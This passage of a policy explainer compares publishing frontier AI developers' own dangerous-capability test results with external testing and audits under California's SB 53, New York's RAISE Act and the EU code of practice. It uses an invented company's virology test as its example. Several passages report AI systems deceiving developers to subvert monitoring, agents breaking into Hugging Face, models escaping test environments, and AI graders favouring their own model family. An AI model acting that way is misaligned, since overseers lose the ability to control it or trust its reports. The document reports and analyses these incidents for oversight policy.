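# Publishing developers' own safety tests instead of requiring external testing of frontier AI

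## Disclosure, testing and auditing: what the terms mean

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build it, and they test new models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Laws passed since 2025 in California and New York require the largest of these companies to publish how they manage such risks and what their own tests found. Neither law requires anyone outside the company to test the model or check the report. The European Union's code of practice is similar, but it involves more reporting to a regulator and calls for outside evaluators under certain conditions.

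The Californian law follows the principle of "trust but verify" set out by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. The report called for companies to publish more about their systems and for independent ways to verify safety claims. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain that companies, which hold most of the expertise, are meant to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify it. How far safety claims can be verified through publication alone depends on what a published test result contains and what an outsider could add to it.

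### What a dangerous-capability test measures

A foundation model is an AI system that is trained with very large amounts of data and computing power and can serve many different uses. Bommasani and colleagues reserve the term "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. The state laws instead set thresholds for training computation and company revenue.

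A model's abilities emerge from training, so the developer has to find out afterwards what it can do. A dangerous-capability test is an attempt to assess one harmful ability. It starts from a threat model, a description of who might misuse the system, how, and with what help from it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an example: a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree wants to synthesise a dangerous pathogen but is held back by a lack of specialised laboratory technique.

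Testers cannot let such a group try, so they use indirect measures. The most common is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Testers also use red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous output, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Each result is evidence about one ability under one set of conditions, and inferring risk from it requires judgement.

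### How a result becomes a published sentence

In this invented example, a company called Alder is about to release a model, Alder 4, and wants to know whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Alder lists this danger in its frontier AI framework, the published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its most capable models. The company's safety team writes 100 questions, each describing a failed virology experiment and asking for a short written explanation of what went wrong. Twenty science graduates with no experience of laboratory virology answer the questions and score 50% on average.

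Before running the test, the team decides how to interpret the score. Explaining a failed experiment in writing is easier than carrying out an experiment, so a model that does worse than the graduates is unlikely to be much use to a novice in a laboratory. The team will therefore "rule out" the capability if the model scores below 50%, and run further tests if it scores 50% or more. McCaslin and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds in advance, because a team that already knows the score is a less impartial judge of what it means.

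The team then takes a version of the model from several weeks before release and switches off its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. Attackers often get around safeguards, so a test that leaves them on can miss an ability the model still has. But removing them can also lower the score. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without on two chemical and biological tests, and they advise testing both.

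Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Alder's team uses a plain prompt, allows one attempt per question and provides no web search. A second AI model grades the answers against a key, and biologists check a tenth of the grades. Automated grading needs checking because researchers have found that AI graders recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously. Over ten complete runs, the model averages 44%, and its best score is 51%.

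Alder now writes its transparency report, the document a developer publishes with a new model to summarise its risk assessments, often as part of a longer "system card". The report includes the sentence "Alder 4 does not give novices meaningful help with biological weapons." Readers cannot tell from this that the team tested an early version, that the model had no search tool, or that one run crossed the threshold.

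A fuller report would include those things. STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting them, covering the threat model, how the test was built and graded, the elicitation, the scores, the human comparison and the interpretation. Some real reports openly acknowledge their limits. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) ties its chemical and biological tests to two outcomes that Meta's framework defines as catastrophic, weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill and high-impact biological weapons in the hands of experts. It also warns that the tests concentrate on knowledge and experimental design, and leave out other abilities that could matter in real use.

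### Self-assessment, external testing, compliance audit and government approval

Alder has published a self-assessment, meaning that the company designed, ran and interpreted the test itself. Readers learn what Alder claims and can hold the company to it later. If the report is detailed, a specialist can also criticise the method, for instance by objecting that a real attacker would have a search engine. But no reader can tell from the document whether Alder ran the test ten times, or ran it thirty times and reported the ten lowest scores. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluation behind it is highly flawed. Some details must also be withheld, since a sample question about enhancing a pathogen could itself help an attacker. In those cases, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the material to an independent body,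 such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about it.

External testing means that people who do not work for the developer test the model itself. Suppose Alder gives outside biologists the version without safeguards. They ask it Alder's 100 questions again, allow web searches, and count the best of five attempts at each question, and the model scores 58%. Readers now learn that "ruled out" was too strong and that Alder's own rule would have called for more tests. They do not learn whether Alder kept the other promises in its framework, or whether the result will hold after the next model update.

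What an external test can show depends on the evaluators' access. If the biologists had used only the public product, the safeguards would have blocked most of their questions, and they could not have told whether the model lacked the knowledge or the safeguards were withholding it. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only "black-box" access, which lets them send prompts and read replies but not examine the model's internal workings. Independence is also a problem, because evaluators usually work under contract to the company whose model they test. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

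A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what a law or its own framework requires. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough to contain the risk. They call the voluntary kind a "review" and reserve "audit" for legal duties, but here "compliance audit" covers both. The auditor may read internal reports, interview staff and inspect code without querying the model.

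Alder's framework might require a biological test before every release, a threshold set in advance and the signature of a safety committee. An auditor who finds that Alder did all of these will correctly report that it complied. The reader can then be fairly sure that the test took place and that somebody senior saw the result. The report won't mention the missing search tool, because the framework didn't require one. A company with an excellent test can also fail its audit because the committee signed a day late. Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028, as Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

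Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean something much broader than a compliance audit. Their auditors would verify a company's safety claims and evaluate its systems and practices, with deep access to information the company does not publish. An announcement that a developer "has been audited" could therefore refer to an inspection of paperwork or to months of work on the model.

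Government approval before release is a decision by the state that a product may go on the market. Medicines in the United States have needed it since a toxic preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. If a regulator approved Alder 4, a reader would learn from the approval alone that officials had found it acceptable under some standard, but not what the standard was or whether the officials had tested the model or only read Alder's report.

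The United States has no such requirement for AI models. The nearest equivalent is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed in June. Under the order, agencies design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits (section 3(c)). The order selects models by their ability in cyber operations, so a developer could complete the process without producing any evidence about biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists further gaps, including that major developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find the risks.

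In practice the line is less clean. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the scheme as licensing in all but name, and noted in October that the administration had still not published its terms. The government can also stop a model without any approval scheme. Anthropic said that US export controls had halted access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, and that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, as The News International reported in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

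### The four jobs of external testing

Alder's sentence could let a reader down in several ways, and each of them gives an outside tester something to do. External testing has four jobs:

1. to check that the reported result is true;
2. to check that the test was good enough to support the conclusion;
3. to make results comparable across companies;
4. to trigger a consequence when the result is bad.

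The first job is verification, which means checking a developer's claim against evidence that the developer did not select. For Alder, an outsider would look at the complete logs, count the runs, confirm which version the team tested, and repeat some of the runs. Outright deception about safety is a realistic worry. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Nobody could tell from the public evidence about Alder whether its 44% figure was honest or doctored.

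Alder's report could describe the test accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion, which is why the second job is separate. Part of the problem is statistical. If the 100 questions are a random sample of all those the team might have asked, the standard error of a 44% score on a single run is √(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 34% to 54%, so the test could not rule out a true score at or above the 50% threshold. With 400 questions, the interval would shrink to about 39% to 49%, just below the threshold. Repeating the run on the same 100 questions would remove only some of the uncertainty, because the part that comes from the choice of questions would remain.

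Elicitation usually matters more than sample size. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Davidson and colleagues that a single technique, such as training a model to use tools or prompting it to reason in steps, can raise its scores to the level of much larger models. A developer has little commercial reason to look hard for a result that would delay its own product. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a structural conflict of interest, and add that close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts even when they act in good faith. Outside testers with their own methods can remedy both problems if they have enough time and access to try harder than the developer did.

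For the third job, suppose a rival company, Rowan, publishes the same sentence about its own model, but used multiple-choice questions, left the safeguards on and compared the model with professors of virology. The two results would have almost nothing in common. Even a shared benchmark does not guarantee a fair comparison. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI rewrote the multiple-choice questions in a public test called ProtocolQA as open-ended ones, to make the test harder and more realistic. That may well have improved the test, but the scores can no longer be compared with anyone else's. An outside body that put the same questions to both models under the same conditions would solve the problem. External testing as companies now arrange it often does not, because each evaluator works under a separate confidential contract.

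The fourth job is the only one that no tester can do alone. The outside biologists' finding of 58% has no consequence unless a law, a contract or the company's own framework attaches one. Homewood and colleagues set out a range of responses for a company that breaks its framework, from carrying on regardless to delaying some actions until the most important failings, or all of them, are fixed. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would go further, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Independent evaluators who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The risk would have to be a foreseeable and imminent one of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50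 people. A score of 58% on questions about failed experiments would almost certainly not meet that threshold, so it would not lead to a suspension.

A self-assessment can also have consequences. Alder could commit in its framework to hold back any model that scores 50% or more. The commitment would be real, but Alder would also choose the questions, the prompt and the number of attempts that determine the score.

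## What the California, New York and EU rules require developers to publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, making a voluntary commitment like Alder's a legal duty. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, copies most of SB 53's provisions and takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, a code of practice explains how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Unlike the state laws, the code requires outside testing, with two exceptions.

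### SB 53: the frontier AI framework

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it with further training. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer with less revenue has far fewer duties, even if its model is equally powerful.

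The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that builds up over separate incidents, however large the total, and risk from information that is already publicly available in much the same form.

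Each large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
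5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. securing unreleased model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company internally so that staff follow these processes;
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

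The law lists the subjects a developer must address but lets the developer decide what to say about each. It does not set a capability threshold, name a test or specify how much effort a company must put into elicitation. A developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but on a plain reading, it can comply by saying that it uses none. The item on national and international standards comes closest to setting an external benchmark, but it also requires only a description of the developer's approach.

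The law requires a developer to comply with its own framework. Suppose Alder promises in its framework to hold back any model that scores 50% or more on its virology test. If Alder then released a model that had scored 55%, it would break the law, and California's Attorney General could seek a civil penalty. If Alder promises only to "take test results into account", it is hard to see what release could violate the framework. Specific promises therefore carry more legal risk, which gives cautious developers a reason to make general ones.

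Developers can also change the promises in their frameworks. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The state does not approve the change or judge the reasons. Alder could raise its threshold from 50% to 60% this week and wait until next month to publish the new version and explain why. Readers could then compare the two versions and see what the company had relaxed.

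### SB 53: the transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report has to contain only basic product information: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

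A large developer must also include summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to fulfil the framework. It can put all this in a system card instead of a separate document. The law encourages but does not require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

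Alder might comply with SB 53 by reporting, in three sentences, that it tested whether Alder 4 could explain failed virology experiments, that the model scored below the threshold in its framework, and that no third-party evaluators took part. SB 53 does not specifically require Alder to add that it tested an early version, that the model had no search tool, or that one run in ten crossed the threshold. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so some omissions could be unlawful, but it has no list like STREAM's of details that a summary must contain.

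The item on third parties is useful because if a company has to admit that no outsider took part, journalists and customers can ask why. But "the extent to which" evaluators were involved is a loose phrase. A short summary could sound much the same whether a developer let a contractor try the public product for two days or gave a research group two months with a version without safeguards.

Companies decide what to redact from these documents without first asking the state. They may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 does not require them to send it to anyone.

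### SB 53: confidential reports and incidents

Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model. The law does not count a company's own use of a model as deployment, or outside access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Instead, each large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them.

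All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must also report critical safety incidents to the office. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
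- a model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

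This definition is narrow. For example, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models under test generated more than 700 autonomous agents, which worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The article mentions no deaths, injuries or losses near $1 billion. On those facts, only the item on deception could make the attack a critical safety incident. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI itself and whether the test was "designed to elicit" what they did. The developer would judge this first, and the state might never learn of an event that the developer decided not to report.

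The state could learn of such an event in two other ways. Members of the public can report incidents, although the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

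This protection could matter a great deal if Alder ran its test thirty times and published only the ten lowest scores, which no reader of its report could detect. A member of the safety team would know, and could tell the Attorney General that the published result was misleading. But somebody has to be willing to come forward, and the protection does not help if the whole team believes a weak test is sound.

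The Office of Emergency Services has little power to investigate on its own. SB 53 does not authorise it to test models or to set rules for the content of frameworks. The office may adopt regulations that accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's. From January 2027, it must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year to the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model.

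### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a bill that rewrote it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text of the second bill, S 8828, published by the New York State Senate, repeats most of SB 53 almost word for word. It has the same thresholds for computation and revenue, definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, ten subjects, and rules on redaction.

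Another law firm's comparison, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, calls the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports identical. The wording differs slightly, because New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A strict regulator might be able to use "in detail" against a vague framework, but the New York law sets no standard for a good description and requires neither an external test nor a compliance audit.

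Incident reports are due much sooner in New York. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot wait to finish a long internal investigation. New York also gives developers less freedom over when they submit their confidential summaries of internal-use risks. They need the state's agreement to use a schedule other than every three months, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter. Morrison Foerster points out that New York's law has no whistleblower protections of its own, which makes it weaker in that respect.

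The most important difference is that New York is setting up a specialised regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with DIGIT, identify their owners and three points of contact, and share the cost of running it. DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks. DWT contrast this with SB 53, which gives no state agency a broad rulemaking power. But the clause on further requirements mentions only reporting and publication, not testing, so DIGIT probably could not use it to make external tests compulsory.

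Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By November, the office had opened a registration portal that large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must use by January 1, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that her office has encouraged complaints from whistleblowers in the AI industry, which may partly make up for the missing protections.

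New York has also begun to build something closer to external testing, though outside the RAISE Act. In November, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. A group of 80 researchers there will independently test the safety and security of AI systems, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. The Paypers reports that the centre will also help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. However, S 8828 gives the centre no role and doesn't require developers to give its researchers access. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly and has no access to unreleased models. If its researchers have to work through public products, they will face the same obstacle as biologists who test Alder 4 with its safeguards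 on.

Both state laws could face a federal challenge. An executive order from President Trump directs agencies to contest state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". In April, DWT said the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter turns these duties into detailed commitments.

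Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, and other providers must show compliance another way. The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Signatories write a framework for their models and a Model Report for each one, and send both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They send the framework unredacted within five business days of adopting it. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, although a company acting in good faith can submit an interim report by then and the full version up to 15 business days later.

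A Model Report must include much of what Alder's public summary left out. The developer must explain how it ran and scored its evaluations, how it elicited the model's abilities, how the scores compare with human performance where that comparison applies, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. With samples from Alder's test, officials could judge whether the questions were hard enough and the grading fair. They would still depend on Alder to draw the samples honestly and disclose every run.

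The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the signatories' safeguards. The code therefore requires less publication than SB 53, which requires every large developer to publish its framework and a report with each new frontier model.

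The code is much more demanding on external testing. In addition to the developer's own evaluations, suitably qualified independent evaluators must test the model for systemic risks, unless one of two exceptions applies:

1. the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer already has good grounds to consider acceptable;
2. the developer fails to find qualified evaluators despite an early search, which must include a public call open for 20 business days.

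To count as similarly safe, a model must not give rise to materially different risk scenarios, must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks (apart from a negligible margin of error), and must have no known differences that could be expected to increase the risk materially. The exception therefore mostly applies to models that add little new danger, which could include smaller, cheaper versions of existing models. A new flagship that clearly outperforms its predecessor on those benchmarks could not qualify.

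The exception for a failed search is more troubling, because it can apply to the most capable model on the market. A developer that finds no evaluators can still release the model, though it has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Whichever exception it uses, it must justify the absence of external evaluators to the AI Office in its Model Report, but the public may not see that justification.

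If neither exception applied, Alder would have to give outside biologists enough access, information and time to test the model properly. But Alder would still choose the evaluators, so they would continue to worry about being let back in.

The code's reporting rules also cover more incidents than the American ones. Signatories have two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A developer may therefore have to report a cyberattack by its own agents even if nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion.

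### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Late that month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. The first covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to recipients including developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies. In a lawyer's analysis from December, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler says the request was less simple than its heading, "Simple request for information", suggests.

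These requests let the Commission check providers' claims in a way that neither American state's disclosure law allows. Officials choose the questions, and each request must warn the provider of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. The Commission is building secure test environments for such evaluations and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled.

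Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that the companies had replied and that the AI Office was analysing their answers. She said the AI Act obliges companies to have external experts test very capable models. The text of the Act does not support that reading on its own. It requires evaluation and adversarial testing, and one of its recitals allows the testing to be either internal or external and independent. The explicit requirement for outside evaluators comes from the code, so a company that has not signed it could argue that a rigorous internal test is enough.

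On November 6, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. According to ECO, Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still did not know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Her remarks are one official's account, but they point to a weakness in any system of self-reporting. A regulator that relies on developers' reports will miss incidents the developers did not notice.

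In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) wrote in October, citing Euronews, that the AI Office was investigating the two companies. Constantin also wrote that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents. Three weeks later, Virkkunen described investigations as a possible next step, which suggests that the office had asked questions but not yet opened formal proceedings.

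### The three rules compared

| Rule | What is public | What only a regulator sees | What anyone outside the company must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The framework; material changes with reasons, within 30 days; a transparency report with each new model, subject to redactions | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months; incident reports within 15 days | Nothing in the framework or transparency report. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports. |
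| New York, amended RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The same documents as in California, with the framework "in detail"; a list of registered large developers | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months; incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing in the framework or transparency report. DIGIT must review developers' incident reports. |
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter (signatories only) | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks | The full framework and Model Reports, with test methods and random samples; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Independent evaluators must test the model unless it is similarly safe or a proper search finds no one qualified. The AI Office may run its own evaluation but does not have to. |

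## Why disclosure duties passed and audit duties were removed, 2024 to early 2026

California and New York both considered requiring outside audits before they settled for disclosure. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which required annual audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. An Assembly committee added a weaker audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, and lawmakers deleted it seven weeks later. New York's RAISE Act required annual audits as introduced, but that requirement was almost certainly gone by the time the legislature voted in June 2025.

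All three bills called for compliance audits, but none would have required developers to let outsiders test their models. Even so, an auditor with access to Alder's records could have found out how many times the company ran its virology test.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor to assess their compliance, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) for a July 2025 hearing on SB 53. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set the auditing standards.

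Besides audits, the bill would have required developers to have safety protocols in place before training began and to be able to shut a model down completely. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

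Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He did not mention audits in the long passages of his veto message that the committee reprinted. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

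The message is therefore weak evidence that Newsom opposed audits. It may not fully reflect his other objections either, because he signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models and places most of its duties on companies with high revenue. By then the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the new board and the audits had all been dropped, which suggests that how demanding the duties were mattered at least as much as which models they covered.

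### SB 53: an audit clause added in July and deleted in September

After the veto, Newsom convened the working group behind the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which recommended third-party assessment alongside disclosure. When SB 53 reached the Assembly privacy committee in July 2025, it required disclosure but not audits. The committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, saw this as a gap. In its analysis, it compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams and argued that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification". Wiener agreed to amend the bill.

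From January 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have reported on two things:

- whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety protocol (the July bill's name for what became the frontier AI framework), with any instances of substantial noncompliance;
- any parts of the protocol too unclear for anyone to determine whether the developer had complied.

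The second item would have made it riskier for developers to make vague promises, such as to "take test results into account", because an auditor would have had to report that nobody could check those promises.

Auditors would have had access to all the documents the developer produced to comply with the law, and anything else reasonably necessary. They would have needed experts in both corporate compliance and AI safety. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a penalty of up to $10,000.

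However, the committee's own amendment did not require auditors to assess whether the protocol was any good, although the committee hoped they would evaluate whether developers used appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk. An auditor could have confirmed that Alder followed its protocol without objecting to the missing search tool.

The committee passed this version 10–0, with five members not voting. In early September, lawmakers removed the audits and made many other cuts. In a second analysis, for a hearing on September 11, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and listed the audits first among the changes. It did not say which opponents had objected to the audits or why. The committee passed the narrower bill 12–1, so its votes give no sign that the audit clause had made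 the bill harder to pass there.

Several other changes also made outside checking harder:

- In July, a transparency report had to state how much time and access outside evaluators had before release, whether they were independent, and how the developer had restricted their work or what they could say about it. By September, it had to summarise only the extent to which evaluators were involved.
- The July protocol had to explain how far outsiders could reproduce the developer's assessments. The September bill dropped this.
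- The July bill protected contractors who reported dangers, and it stopped developers from using contracts to prevent outside evaluators from going to the Attorney General. The September version protected only employees. The September analysis notes that this left out red-teamers and auditors.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, and could send confidential summaries to the state instead.

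Many of the September changes closely followed requests that the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had made in a July letter, but the match was not complete.

| What the trade groups wanted in July 2025 | What the September text did |
|---|---|
| Reduce transparency reports to high-level summaries and let developers rely on model cards | Required only summaries, which developers can include in a system card |
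| Stop requiring descriptions "in specific detail" | Required developers to describe how they "approach" each subject |
| Keep contractors out of the definition of "employee" in the whistleblower rules | Removed protection for contractors altogether |
| Prohibit false statements only if they are intentional, or at least reckless | Exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith |
| Limit the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers | Removed the power and asked the Department of Technology to advise the legislature |
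| Base coverage on a model's risk instead of the developer's size | Kept a size test and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million |
| Give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation | Gave them no such period |

Audits are missing from the table because the July letter responded to a draft written before the committee added them. The trade groups' next letter responded to the September text, which no longer included audits. Any objections to the audit clause must have come between the two letters, and neither committee analysis reprints one.

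Anthropic also joined the bill's registered supporters, appearing in the September list but not the July one. In its letter, the company praised SB 53 for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. The letter does not discuss audits, and the bill changed in many ways at once, so Anthropic may have waited for reasons other than the audit requirement.

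### RAISE: an audit clause that disappeared before the vote

New York's bill also lost its audit requirement, but in a different way. As introduced by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, the RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

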